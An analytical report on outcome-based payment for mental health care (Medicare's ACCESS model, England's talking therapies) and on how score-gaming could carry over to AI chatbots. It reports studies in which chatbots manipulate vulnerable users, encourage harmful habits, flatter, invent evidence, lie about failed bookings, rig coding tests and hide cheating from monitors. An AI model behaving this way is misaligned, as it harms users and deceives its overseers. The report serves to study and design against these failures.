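In April 2026, CMS (2026) published a list of more than 150 organisations it had accepted, most of which had never served Medicare patients. About 90 entries listed depression and anxiety, including those for Limbic Care, Headspace and April Health by Wysa. Slingshot AI, which makes Ash, had signed up for all four groups of conditions. Acceptance didn't guarantee that a company would take part. Payerchin (2026) reported in *New Medicare ACCESS model aims to reward results, not volume* that by mid-September CMS had accepted 160 organisations, and insurers covering 165 million Americans had pledged to adopt similar payments.

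The most common complaint is that the programme pays too little. The $180 for a year of depression care is $15 a month, which is unlikely to cover regular sessions with a human therapist. Becker's Behavioral Health's *‘The economics just don’t work’* quotes Anh Kremer in its title. She is an executive at a Minnesota mental health provider and had welcomed the idea of the programme until she saw the rates. Fierce Healthcare's *A deeper dive into the ACCESS Model* reports that two large digital health companies, Omada Health and Hinge Health, chose not to apply this year. Longyear expects many of those that did join to leave.

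CMS set low payment rates partly because it wants companies to use technology efficiently. Low rates favour products that cost almost nothing to provide to one more patient, as is often true of AI systems. They also leave little money for human staff to call a patient who has stopped answering or to notice that a falling score doesn't match how the patient sounds.

Michael Barr, a physician, argues in *VBC Risk Is Outpacing Provider Readiness, CMS Must Act* (2026) that Medicare's new payment schemes, including ACCESS, are increasing providers' financial risk faster than many of them can build the data systems they need. Software companies should find building these systems easier than small clinics do, so ACCESS may favour whoever is best at collecting scores.

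Trestman's main worry is safety. He told Rebernik that the programme "skips over the validation stage" and turns patients into beta testers, usually without their knowing it. Through a related pilot called TEMPO, the Food and Drug Administration can let companies in ACCESS use some medical software before authorising it. Patients must consent to the use of such a device, which answers part of Trestman's complaint, but consent doesn't make an untested product safer. Trestman also sees a possible benefit, because there are too few therapists and good software could help people practise CBT between sessions.

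CMS's Innovation Center, which runs ACCESS, has a mixed record. Rebernik cites a 2023 Congressional Budget Office analysis that found the centre had increased federal spending by more than $5 billion over its first decade.

ACCESS has no outcome results yet. Companies can report final depression or anxiety scores from 6 January 2027 at the earliest, and they have until early September 2027 to report on the first patients. CMS may already have some interim scores, because companies report every three months. It has nevertheless decided to expand ACCESS from spring 2027 to cover heart failure, chronic lung disease, substance use disorders and giving up tobacco (Vaidya, 2026, *CMS to add more chronic conditions to ACCESS model in 2027*).

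## Which distortions carry over to AI systems

A company that runs an AI system on outcome scores may have the same incentives as an English therapy service, but it may not respond to them in the same way. A distortion should carry over to an AI system if four premises hold:

- Control: the system, or the company that owns it, can change who counts, when users give their scores or what they read and hear.
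- Cheapness: making that change raises the score with less effort than helping people would.
- Feedback: the training process or the company gets enough information to discover that the change works.
- No barrier: no rule, safeguard or competing interest prevents it.

The main difference between training and auditing is that training feeds the score back into the AI system, so the system can learn a trick that nobody has thought of. An audit doesn't feed the score back, so any distortion has to come from people at the company who want a good result, much as it would in an English therapy service.

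### Case selection

Suppose 1,000 people start using a depression chatbot and 400 recover, a rate of 40%. If 300 of the other 600 leave too early to be counted, the rate rises to 400 ÷ 700 = 57%, though nobody is better off. Some of the 300 may be worse off, if the chatbot would have helped them a little or if the experience puts them off seeking help elsewhere.

The chatbot could drive people away without refusing anyone, for example by answering a long message about debt with a breathing exercise, or by setting homework that a severely depressed person can't face. Someone who read one of these conversations would probably see only a clumsy reply. Driving people away also takes much less effort than helping them, since recovery takes weeks and a few irritating replies may be enough to make a person leave. But the company benefits only if the figures exclude people who leave. Under ACCESS,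 which counts them as failures, it gains nothing by losing them.

Whether the model would learn the trick in training depends on how the developer handles missing scores. Suppose the model gets a reward of 1 for each user who recovers and 0 for each who doesn't, and the training software compares each reward with the average, 0.4. One kind of user has only a 10% chance of recovering.

- If the developer discards conversations that have no final score, keeping this user earns 0.1 − 0.4 = −0.3 on average, and losing the user earns 0. Training will make replies that keep such people less likely.
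- If the developer counts a missing score as a failure, losing the user earns 0 − 0.4 = −0.4, so training favours keeping them.
- If the software compares each result with what it would expect for that particular user (0.1), keeping and losing the user both earn 0 on average, and there is no push either way.

A developer could therefore create the problem by accident, with a routine decision to leave out incomplete records.

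The model would also have to recognise unpromising users, which is easy if it can see their first PHQ-9 score. Software can pick up on less obvious signs too. One example comes from *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), a survey for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which warns about the dangers of advanced AI. Systems meant to detect pneumonia in chest scans learned to recognise scans from hospitals where pneumonia was common, and did much worse on unfamiliar scans.

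*Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) studies learning software that changes its own future users. A news site's recommendation software can predict clicks better by learning what readers like, or by driving away readers who are hard to predict. Software rewarded only for the present click should have no incentive to drive readers away, because the benefit is in predicting later clicks.

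Krueger and colleagues tested this with a game in which a player can give up half a point now to gain a full point in the next round. Software that learned only from the current round's reward almost never made the trade, as intended. The researchers then trained many copies in parallel and regularly replaced the worst fifth with duplicates of the best fifth. Many copies now made the trade, although the game's rewards had not changed, because selection favoured copies that were benefiting from trades they had made in earlier rounds.

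In a simulated news site, the same kind of selection made predictions accurate sooner, but it also changed the audience faster. After a few hundred steps, usually only one type of reader was left. Krueger and colleagues had built the site so that disappointed readers would leave, so we can't use the simulation to estimate how strong the effect would be on a real site. As a remedy, they kept moving each copy to a different version of the environment so that it could not benefit from its own sacrifices. This worked in the simple game but not on the news site.

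A company that tests several versions of a chatbot and keeps the one with the best recovery rate selects in a similar way. A version that drives away 300 unpromising users would have a recovery rate of 57%, compared with 40% for an otherwise identical version. A manager who saw that it had produced only 700 final scores might ask why, but software that ranked versions by recovery rate alone would still put it first.

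The main barrier is that a company that sells subscriptions loses income when people leave. This barrier is weaker if an insurer pays by results and each extra user costs money to support.

Case selection is a plausible but unproven risk when AI systems are trained on outcomes. Arithmetic and simulations suggest it can happen, but nobody seems to have measured it in a deployed chatbot. Case selection is likely to distort audits wherever a company chooses its own users and reports only on those who stay. This can happen without the software learning anything. American addiction programmes and dialysis centres have changed their mix of patients under similar incentives.

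### Discharge timing

An English therapist gets a new score when the patient comes to a session. An app can request one at any hour, and moving the request from Monday evening to Saturday morning takes almost no effort.

The feedback is also unusually fast. A company has to wait weeks to learn whether a new style of conversation helps people. To learn whether they give lower scores on Saturdays, it can ask the same people at both times. If a PHQ-9 score varies by chance with a standard deviation of 2 points, the difference between two scores from one person varies by 2 × √2 = 2.8 points. The number of people needed to detect a one-point difference is then about

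n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × 2.8² ÷ 1² = 61

Comparing two versions of a chatbot on separate groups takes about 560 people per version to detect the same difference. Real moods vary more than this calculation assumes, so the number would be higher. The effect might be small, because the PHQ-9 asks about the past two weeks, though people's answers may still depend on how they feel when they fill it in.

Safety training is unlikely to stop a model from timing questionnaires to get better scores, because it mostly teaches the model to avoid harmful replies, and sending a questionnaire on a Saturday morning isn't harmful. A fixed schedule that the model can't change would prevent most of this, but the model could still send a cheerful message just before the questionnaire was due.

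Training has already changed the point at which a widely used chatbot ends its conversations. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained versions of Meta's assistant partly on the heart-shaped "Love" reactions users can give a reply. Only about 0.1% of replies get one, so they built a second model to predict which replies would, and used its predictions as part of the reward. They tested each version on real users, with at least a million prompts per version.

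| | No weight on hearts | Moderate weight | Heavy weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in heart reactions | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| Change in helpfulness score | – | −4% | −16% |
| Replies containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

People often give a heart at the end of a pleasant conversation, and messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as others to get one, so the model learned to say goodbye. Both retrained versions also asked about half as many follow-up questions as the original. When one user typed gibberish, the version with the heaviest weight on hearts said goodbye repeatedly.

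Ending a chat has a similar mechanism to discharging a patient on a good score, although a chat isn't a course of treatment. A different reward can lead an AI system to prolong chats instead. Participants in *Engagement-Optimized Care* (2026), a study of people's use of chatbots for mental health, complained that every chat ended with more questions, which they saw as a way to keep them using the product. The study argues that users need breaks between conversations, as patients do between sessions, to practise coping by themselves.

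In training, a timing distortion is likely if the model decides when to ask for scores or close a case. Meta's experiment is good evidence for this because it measured a change in behaviour among real users, though it didn't measure any harm to them. The distortion is unlikely if the schedule is fixed. In auditing, favourable timing is likely when companies choose the date, as ACCESS lets them do within a window of several months. They have little opportunity to do this if an evaluator tests everyone on the same day.

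### Treatment content

A chatbot writes its whole side of the conversation, so training can change the content of treatment more easily than anything else. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) reports one of the most relevant experiments. The researchers started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that already had safety training, and used language models to simulate its users. In a setting called "therapy-talk", a simulated user described a problem, such as a temptation to take drugs, and rated the chatbot's reply. Over several rounds, the researchers trained the chatbot to write more like its best-rated replies and less like its worst-rated ones.

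At first, every simulated user wanted an excuse to give in and rated encouragement highly. The chatbot had given almost entirely harmless advice before training, but within a few rounds it was encouraging drug use, theft and violence.

The researchers then made most of the users prefer sound advice, so that only some, whom they called "gameable", still rewarded harmful encouragement. Even when just 2% of users were gameable, the chatbot learned to encourage those users' harmful habits while giving everyone else proper advice. It could use notes about each user's character to tell the two groups apart. The result held even when the notes did not describe gameable users as gullible.

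In another setting, the chatbot tried to book travel for a user, but the booking system failed and the user couldn't see the error. The chatbot learned to say that the booking had succeeded, or to talk the user out of the trip.

Williams and colleagues tried two main remedies:

- They mixed ordinary safety training into every round. This did little to reduce the harm, even when it made up 75% of the training data, but it improved the chatbot's scores on standard safety tests.
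- They had another AI model remove harmful conversations from the training data. This often helped, but the chatbot could still learn harmful behaviour from borderline cases that the filter let through. In the booking setting, it stopped lying about successful bookings and more often steered users away from booking.

Published tests for flattery and toxic language mostly failed to detect the problem. When 2% of users in training were gameable, the therapy chatbot scored the same on these tests as the original model.

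An audit of average symptoms could miss it too. If 2% of users ended up 5 points worse on the PHQ-9, the average would rise by only 0.1 points (0.02 × 5). With ordinary variation between patients, an evaluator would need about 56,000 users in each group to detect that.

The experiment has important limits. The researchers wrote the instructions for the simulated users, so the experiment can't show how many real people would reward harmful advice. The conversations were also only one or two exchanges long. The chatbot was rewarded for user satisfaction, which is easier to improve with flattery than a depression score is. For example, encouraging someone to drink might please them at the time but raise their PHQ-9 depression score a month later.

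### Later experiments on persuasion and harmful advice

Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, used a reward closer to a symptom questionnaire, because it was a number the listener reported. Their models played prosecutors in historical trials from London's Old Bailey. Another model played a juror and reported the probability that it would convict. The prosecutor had a fixed list of evidence and received a higher reward the more it raised that probability over three rounds of argument.

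Among jurors whose belief started at 10%, training a small model raised the average shift in belief from 49 to 86 percentage points. It also raised the number of invented claims from about one per trial to more than six. The habit carried over when the model played a nutritionist advising a patient, a role the researchers had not trained it for.

Sound arguments also tended to persuade the juror, so the model didn't have to invent evidence to earn the reward, but an invented claim earned the same reward as a true one. The best remedy combined instructions about acceptable persuasion, examples of honest argument and a penalty for misconduct. Training the model to recognise invented claims did not reliably make it more honest.

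Larger models are safer in some settings and more dangerous in others. In *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL*, Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2026) trained 11 models in three settings adapted from Williams and colleagues. In therapy-talk, larger models exploited gameable users less, with a rank correlation of −0.84 between size and harm. But larger models did more harm when a general-purpose chatbot advised people who were thinking of trying something harmful for the first time, with a correlation of +0.81.

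Telling the general-purpose chatbot that it was a therapist was enough to remove the link between model size and harm. Larger models seemed better at acting on a clear cue to be careful, but also better at noticing from a user's writing style that the user wanted approval. Two medium-sized models without safety training did about as badly in therapy conversations as the smallest chatbots, so the protection came from safety training rather than size, though it was unreliable. The models' replies before training were also a poor guide to which models would later become harmful.

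El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, found the same pattern in simulated markets, elections and social media, even though they had told the models to stay truthful. A 6.3% rise in sales came with 14.0% more deceptive marketing, and a 7.5% rise in social media engagement came with 188.6% more disinformation.

*Bloom* (2025), a four-week test of an AI health coach with real people, suggests that questionnaire answers can change before behaviour does. People who used the coach reported stronger beliefs that physical activity was good for them, but their wearable devices showed no clear advantage over people without it. The change in attitude was probably genuine and might lead to more exercise later. But a company that rewarded the coach for questionnaire answers would have been rewarding an improvement that didn't show up in behaviour.

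### The GPT-4o update

A similar problem reached the public in April 2025. On 25 April, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then a main model behind ChatGPT. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward, which had been limiting flattery. Because several things changed at once, nobody can say how much of the problem came from the ratings.

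OpenAI's standard tests had found no problems, and the small group of users who tried the new version liked it. Some expert testers said that the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for flattery and released the update because the other results were good. It later called this the wrong decision. The checks missed the flattery partly because users' approval had served as both a reward in training and a check before release. If people like being flattered, asking them whether they like the new version won't reveal the flattery.

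Training a chatbot on outcomes is very likely to distort what it says, and the evidence for this is stronger than for distortions of case selection or timing. Several experiments have measured the effect, and the GPT-4o episode suggests it can happen in a major product. However, the rewards in these cases were mostly approval or persuasion rather than symptom scores, and nobody has measured the resulting harm to patients. A single audit is unlikely to distort what a chatbot says, because the result doesn't change the model. The risk grows if a company keeps revising its product until it passes.

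### Models that cheat on tests

In programming, developers can score a model's work automatically within minutes, so the feedback is far better than in therapy. A common problem called "reward hacking" is also easy to see in programming. The US standards agency NIST describes it as a model finding an unintended solution that earns a high reward, for example by rigging a program's tests instead of fixing the program.

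*EvalSafetyGap* (2026) reports that DeepSeek-V3 exploited loopholes in 0.6% of cases on one set of tasks, compared with 13.9% for a closely related model trained with more reinforcement learning. The comparison covers only one pair of models, but it fits the idea that training on a score teaches models to look for loopholes.

Telling AI models not to cheat doesn't reliably stop them. In tests from 2025 that Rogero cites, a model cheated in 80% of attempts at a task. Asking it not to cheat made no difference, and asking it to use only the methods the task's designer intended raised the rate to 95%. In July 2026, OpenAI models attacked the computer systems of Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, apparently to cheat on tests they were taking. Studies have found conflicting results on whether more capable models cheat more often, but the ways models cheat have become more sophisticated.

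Most therapy chatbots have no tests they could manipulate. But an AI agent that treated patients and kept their records could fill in a questionnaire for a patient who had stopped replying, as some English therapists say managers encouraged them to do.

### What does not carry over

Some causes of the distortions in England are specific to people. A therapist may discharge a patient early because they fear losing their job, or because they are exhausted and have a long waiting list. An AI model has no job to lose and doesn't get tired.

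Managers and engineers at the company can still lose their jobs, so pressure over results can affect which versions they release and what they report. Removing the therapist also removes someone who might resist that pressure, since therapists in England often disliked what they said managers had asked them to do, and some complained.

Safety training can partly substitute for a professional conscience, but further training can weaken it. Williams and colleagues had a trained chatbot write out its reasoning before it replied to gameable users. The chatbot almost never decided against giving harmful advice, and it usually explained that the advice was good for the user. This written reasoning may not reflect how the chatbot produced its replies, but a supervisor who relied on it would have found little sign of a conflict between the reward and the user's interests.

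### What is new

A therapist who coaches patients' answers affects only their own patients, but a popular chatbot may use the same model for everyone, so a distortion in that model could reach every user. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* said that ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time and that a single default personality couldn't suit them all.

A mistake in a small part of training can also affect the rest of a model's behavior. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* traces ChatGPT's habit of mentioning goblins to the training of an optional "Nerdy" personality, which accidentally rewarded metaphors about creatures. According to The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious*, this personality produced 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of goblin mentions, and the habit spread to ChatGPT's other styles. A habit of reassuring people just before they fill in a questionnaire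 could spread in the same way, and could be more harmful and harder to notice than mentions of goblins.

The same model can treat each user differently. Therapists also adapt to their patients, but training can search millions of conversations for whatever works on a particular kind of person. The 2% of users in the therapy-talk experiment would be 10 million people in an audience of 500 million.

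The most helpful difference is that chatbot companies have complete logs. England's programme has nearly everyone's final scores, but usually no record of what was said in sessions. A chatbot company can search every conversation for coaching, or check whether people who left early had received different replies. Models may even write down what they are doing. According to Rogero, 72% of the exploits in Thaman's *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) came with an explicit written rationale.

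Developers have to be careful how they use such findings in training. *SimHack* (2026), a study of how to predict cheating before training starts, warns that if a monitor's judgements become part of the reward, the model may learn to hide its cheating from the monitor. The same logs can help a company find phrases that reduce symptom scores without helping anyone.

### Whether delayed outcomes are too weak to exploit

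One objection is that a final PHQ-9 score is late and noisy, so if training on it barely teaches a system to give good therapy, it may not teach the system to game the score either.

Williams and colleagues tried training a chatbot over conversations of up to 10 steps, but training became unstable and the chatbot was not much more harmful than one trained over one or two steps. Han and colleagues warn that very long-term signals, such as whether people keep using a chatbot, can be much harder to predict than heart reactions. In Krueger and colleagues' simulated news site, selection caused extra changes in the audience only once the software had become fairly accurate.

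But a weak signal also makes it harder to learn how to help, and changes with larger effects on scores are easier to find. The number of users a company needs to detect a change falls with the square of the effect. It needs about 140 users per version to detect a trick that lowers reported scores by 2 points, but about 2,240, or 16 times as many, to detect a real improvement of half a point.

Companies can also fall back on faster signals. Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that developers already do this when they train on users' immediate approval. OpenAI admitted that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" in its GPT-4o update (quoted in Willison, 2025). The objection is therefore a reason to think today's systems are less likely to learn tricks that take months to work, but users are still exposed to chatbots that learn to please them in the moment.

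### Whether software is easier to test than therapists

Another objection is that developers can test software in ways that would be impossible with therapists. They can give the same model thousands of conversations, or change one detail about a user and compare the replies. Williams and colleagues described two almost identical people, one dependent on the chatbot and one independent, and found that the chatbot encouraged only the dependent one.

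Researchers can also test models on people before release. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) did so in the United States, Britain and India, using conversations about public policy, finance and health. It measured how often a model used manipulative techniques and whether participants changed their beliefs and decisions. Tests like these could catch many problems that an English talking-therapy service would miss.

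However, *Manipulation Is Task-Dependent* (2026) found that the models that manipulated most in one task did not necessarily do so in another. The highest rates appeared only when the instructions explicitly permitted manipulation, which is somewhat reassuring because real products rarely do this.

Cheating can also make a test result almost meaningless. METR (2026), an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, tried to estimate the longest software tasks that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol could complete half the time, measuring each task by how long it would take a person. The estimate was about 11 hours if METR counted attempts that involved cheating as failures, 71 hours if it discarded them and more than 270 hours if it counted them as successes. METR considered none of these figures reliable.

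Evaluators noticed this cheating because the model did it fairly openly. METR warns that if future models show fewer faults, they may just have learned to avoid detection. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) similarly says that a lack of observed failures in its own tests doesn't establish that the model is reliable across settings.

Software is easier to test, as the objection says, but mostly for its developer. Williams and colleagues found that another AI model could recognise the harmful therapy-talk replies when it read conversations like those used in training. An outside evaluator usually doesn't have those conversations, and the general tests available to outsiders did not distinguish the harmful chatbot from the original.

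## Ways of measuring that weaken the distortions

Many of the distortions depend on how a programme counts its results, such as which patients go into the denominator and who picks the date of the last questionnaire. Whoever pays for treatment can change these rules. Most changes make one way of improving the figures harder, but they have drawbacks and can leave another way open.

### Rewarding the gain from treatment

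Wang, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Operationalizing Counterfactual Metrics*, model a regulator that rewards results and a provider that chooses whom to treat. The provider knows how each patient is likely to fare with and without treatment, and picks the patients who bring the highest reward. If Y is a treated patient's outcome and μ₀ is the counterfactual outcome (how the same patient would be expected to fare untreated), the regulator could reward any of these:

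- Average outcome = sum of Y ÷ number treated
- Average gain = sum of (Y − μ₀) ÷ number treated
- Total gain = sum of (Y − μ₀)

Dee and Eve, the invented patients who competed for one free place, show the difference. Dee's PHQ-9 score would end at 13 with therapy and 22 without it, and Eve's at 7 with therapy and 8 without it. Lower scores are better, so each patient's gain from therapy is the untreated score minus the treated one.

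| Who gets therapy | Average final score | Average gain | Total gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eve only | 7 | 1 | 1 |
| Dee only | 13 | 9 | 9 |
| Both | 10 | 5 | 10 |

A service judged on its average final score would treat only Eve. If it were judged on average gain, it would treat only Dee, because Eve's small gain would lower the average. Judging it on total gain would give it a reason to treat both, and to choose Dee if it had only one place.

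Wang and colleagues prove this more generally. In their model, rewarding the average outcome can do unlimited harm, because a provider may treat people whom treatment makes worse off, as long as they still end up well. England's recovery rate is a kind of average outcome. Rewarding average gain avoids that harm but can leave most of those who would benefit untreated. Rewarding total gain makes the provider's best choice also the best one for patients as a whole.

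But nobody can observe μ₀ for a patient who had the treatment. Suppose the regulator knows only that people like Dee and Eve end at 15 on average without therapy, which is correct for the two together. It would credit the service with 15 − 13 = 2 points for Dee and 15 − 7 = 8 points for Eve, and the service would go back to choosing Eve. Wang and colleagues show that the average loss per patient is at most twice the average size of the regulator's error. If the regulator misjudges untreated scores by 2 points on average, the average loss could be as much as 4 points per patient, close to the 5-point fall that counts as success in ACCESS.

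Total gain is also a bad basis for league tables, because larger services accumulate more of it. The paper's remedy is to reweight each service's patients to match a common mix, which doesn't change the incentives. But the model covers only the choice of patients. It treats every final score as accurate, so it doesn't protect against coached answers or questionnaires timed to get better scores.

### Heart surgery report cards

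The best-known evidence that publishing outcomes changes who gets treated comes from coronary bypass surgery, which routes blood around a blocked artery in the heart. New York began publishing hospitals' death rates in December 1990 and individual surgeons' rates in 1992. Pennsylvania began publishing both in November 1992. Both states adjusted the rates for how ill patients were.

Dranove, Kessler and colleagues (2003), in *Is More Information Better?*, compared these two states with the rest of the country, using Medicare records of elderly patients from 1987 to 1994. They looked at everyone admitted with a heart attack as well as everyone who had a bypass. A surgeon can decline to operate, but a hospital can hardly turn away a heart attack, so selection could not easily change that larger group. After publication began:

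- Bypass patients became healthier. Their hospital spending in the year before surgery, a rough sign of how ill they were, fell by about 4% to 5% relative to other states. Heart attack patients showed no such fall.
- The share of heart attack patients who had a bypass within a year rose by 0.6 to 0.9 percentage points, from about 13%. All of the increase was among those who had not been in hospital the year before.
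- Deaths within a year of a bypass fell by about one percentage point.
- Among heart attack patients who had been in hospital the year before, readmissions with heart failure rose by about two percentage points, from a base of 9.4%. Deaths may also have risen, but that result depended on when the researchers assumed the reports took effect.

Anyone who looked only at patients who had surgery would have concluded that care was improving, while sicker heart attack patients were doing worse. This is evidence of harm to patients as well as changed behaviour. Dranove and colleagues also found a benefit, since sicker patients increasingly went to teaching hospitals. They warn that their data cover only the first few years.

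Later studies disagree about how common such selection is. *Do Health Care Report Cards Cause Providers to Select Patients* examined a period when Pennsylvania's hospitals already had a reason to select patients but the public couldn't yet see the reports. The death rate among bypass patients fell by only 0.05 percentage points, which the study interprets as evidence of neither selection nor better surgery. This test is indirect because a death rate doesn't show whom surgeons turned away.

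Evidence on angioplasty, in which doctors open a blocked artery from the inside, is similar. The American College of Cardiology's *Association of Public Reporting for Percutaneous Coronary Intervention* (2012) reports that heart attack patients had the procedure less often in states that published results. The gap was widest for the sickest patients, but overall mortality was no different. In 2006 New York changed its reports to leave out patients in cardiogenic shock, whose hearts can't pump enough blood. Healio's *Change in public reporting standards may lead to greater use of PCI* (2016) reports that these patients then became 28% more likely to get the procedure, compared with a 9% rise in other states. New York's rate had started lower than other states', as *The Double Edged Sword of Public Mortality Reporting* notes, and stayed lower. Some of its rise might have happened anyway, since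 *Rates of Invasive Management of Cardiogenic Shock in New York* found that the share of these patients treated in Michigan rose from 41% to 58% over the same periods.

Publishing individual surgeons' death rates does not seem to have made bowel cancer surgeons in England avoid riskier patients. The NHS began publishing these rates in June 2013. Vallance, Fearnhead and colleagues (2018), in *Effect of public reporting of surgeons’ outcomes on patient selection*, followed 111,431 patients from diagnosis, whether or not they had surgery. The share who had a major operation barely changed (63.3% before publication, 63.2% after), and neither did the predicted risk of those who had planned operations. Among patients who had planned operations, deaths within 90 days fell from 2.8% to 2.1%, a faster fall than the existing trend. However, hospitals' rates had been public since 2010, so any selection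 of patients might have begun before the study period.

Selection is therefore a real risk of publishing outcomes, but it is not inevitable. In *Public Reporting in Cardiothoracic Surgery*, a review of heart and chest surgery, Leivaditis, Mulita and colleagues (2026) describe avoidance of risky patients as the most consistently documented side effect. They also report modest improvements in some outcomes.

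### Counting everyone who starts

If the recovery rate covered everyone who began treatment, a service could no longer raise it by losing unpromising patients after one session. ACCESS already counts drop-outs as failures. But a service could still raise the rate by refusing difficult patients before they start, or by relabelling the first two sessions as an assessment.

Counting everyone referred would deal with that too, but it would also hold services responsible for people who never wanted therapy or who needed a debt adviser instead. With a wider denominator, the figure depends more on things the service can't control.

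Dranove and colleagues found some support for measuring outcomes for everyone with a given illness, instead of only those who had a given operation. California and Wisconsin published death rates this way, and there was no robust sign of selection in either state. This evidence is weak, because those reports used less detailed data and may not have influenced anyone.

### Adjusting for severity and deprivation

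A commissioner can compare each service's recovery rate with the national rate for similar patients. In 2022/23, 42% of patients from the most deprived tenth of areas recovered, compared with 55% from the least deprived tenth. A service that treated only the most deprived group and had a 45% recovery rate would be three points above the national rate for its patients, while one that treated only the least deprived group and had a 52% rate would be three points below.

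Adjusting results for patients' characteristics reduces the incentive to avoid ill or poor patients, but only for characteristics on record. A therapist can hear in a first phone call that someone is ambivalent about treatment, which no database will contain. New York's surgeons selected patients even though the state adjusted its figures. Services can also make patients look more ill than they are, for instance by taking the first score on a bad day. And if poor areas get worse care, adjusting for deprivation treats the worse results as normal.

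Adjusting for only some patient characteristics can even lead to worse outcomes than not adjusting at all. Wang and colleagues built a simulation from the records of 7,264 patients in a larger stroke trial. A statistical model fitted to these records predicted that most of the patients would do better on aspirin alone than with a high dose of the blood thinner heparin added. The simulation rewarded a provider for total gain, but the regulator had to estimate untreated outcomes from limited information. When the regulator had no information about individual patients, the provider's choices left patients 0.049 points worse off on a seven-point scale than if nobody had been given heparin. When the regulator adjusted for age and sex, the loss grew to 0.064 points. It shrank substantially once the regulator knew the most important of the 20 recorded characteristics. Payers for talking therapy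 should therefore test an adjustment before basing payments on it.

### Final scores at a fixed date

If every patient filled in a final PHQ-9 six months after starting, whether or not they were still in treatment, nobody could improve the figures by discharging Fay in a good week. Her chance of counting as recovered would be 23%, compared with 79% if treatment ended at her first low score. The results would also reflect some relapses that England's figures miss.

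People who have left treatment are hard to reach. Medicare has asked its accountable care organisations, groups of providers who share responsibility for a population's care, to report how many depressed patients have symptom scores below a cut-off 12 months later. *Accountable Care Organizations' Performance in Depression* (Counts, Wrenn and Muhlestein, 2019) found a median of 8.33% among the 323 groups that reported a figure above zero for 2017. According to a review it cites, about 53% of people with untreated depression recover within a year. The care surely wasn't harmful enough to explain that gap. Most of it probably arose because providers never contacted patients again, and Medicare paid them for reporting the figure, whatever it was. Without money for follow-up, measuring recovery at a fixed date mainly measures which patients can be reached.

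Services could also concentrate their efforts just before the measurement date, perhaps with a reassuring call. Qiu, Freundlich and colleagues (2019), in *Using a National Representative Sample to Evaluate the Integrity*, looked for something similar in American surgery, where a common measure is the share of patients who die within 30 days. If hospitals were prolonging life support to get past day 30, deaths should jump on days 31 to 35. Across 1.7 million admissions, none of the 158 hospitals showed a significant jump. However, the test covered only deaths in hospital and set a strict threshold for each hospital. A PHQ-9 answer is also much easier to influence than the date of a death.

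### Scores from someone with no stake

An independent caller, rather than the therapist or the app, could ask patients the questions. This would stop staff from filling in forms for absent patients or repeating a questionnaire until the answers improved. It would also make patients less likely to give favourable answers to please their therapist.

Bowel cancer surgery has a version of this safeguard. Deaths come from national records, and audit staff enter most of the other data. Vallance and colleagues found no sign that anyone had started exaggerating patients' risk or relabelling planned operations as urgent to keep them out of the published figures. This is partly because a death is hard to dispute, so the safeguard might work less well for depression.

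If a call cost £20, calling everyone who finished a course in England last year would cost about £13.5 million, and calling a random 5% would cost about £0.7 million. The sample would be less precise. With 300 answers, the estimate of a service's recovery rate would be accurate only to within about six percentage points, which is enough to expose widespread false scores but not to rank services. A service could still coach patients before the call or pass on wrong phone numbers for unhappy ones. The caller should therefore draw the sample from the full list and report how many people couldn't be reached.

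### A second measure without a reward

Therapists who concentrate on the nine symptoms in the PHQ-9 may improve the score more than the patient's life. A measure that doesn't affect payment can reveal this. Dranove and colleagues used the same idea when they examined heart failure and second heart attacks as well as the published death rates.

Other outcome measures for talking therapy have different weaknesses. Diagnostic interviews cover more than the questionnaires but take a skilled assessor's time. Employment is easier to check, but it depends on the local job market, and many people have jobs throughout their depression. Re-referrals are easy to count but are an ambiguous sign of relapse, and a service could reduce them by making it harder for patients to come back.

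If managers start to demand improvements in an unrewarded measure, it becomes a rewarded one. It is more useful as a reason to investigate. If a service's PHQ-9 scores improve for two years while interviews with a random sample of patients show no change, somebody should find out why.

### Payment without a cut-off

Under a cut-off, a patient who improves from severe to moderate depression is scored as a failure. Counts and colleagues warn that paying providers by such a measure could discourage them from treating severe depression. They suggest rewarding the size of the improvement or adjusting for risk.

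If a service can report the best of six weekly scores and earns £100 for each recovery, choosing Fay's best week raises its expected income from £23 to £79. If it instead earns £10 for each point of improvement, her best week earns it about £25 more than a typical week, because the lowest (best) of her six scores is on average 2.5 points below her usual level. The service gains less from choosing Fay's best week under this rule, but it now gains from doing the same for every patient, including those far from the cut-off. It would also earn £10 for every point by which it inflated a patient's first score.

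If payment rises smoothly with improvement, the payer also has to subtract money when patients get worse. Otherwise, a service would earn about £11 from measurement error alone for a patient who hadn't changed, because random falls in the symptom score would bring in money and random rises would cost nothing. The case for smooth payment rests on calculations like this one. A trial that paid some services smoothly and others at a cut-off would be better evidence.

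### A randomised comparison

Two services that help their patients equally can report different recovery rates, because more people in one town would have recovered anyway. Comparing patients with a randomly chosen comparison group removes that difference, along with the effect of regression to the mean. It also comes closest to measuring the total gain in Wang and colleagues' theory, and removes the reward for treating people who would soon be well without help.

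Running a separate trial for every service would be too expensive, since each would need hundreds of patients, half of them untreated. A national trial could instead estimate how different kinds of patients fare without therapy, and commissioners could apply those estimates locally. This works only if the trial's patients resemble those the services treat. The trial would also have to exclude people at high risk of suicide, because withholding care from them would be unethical.

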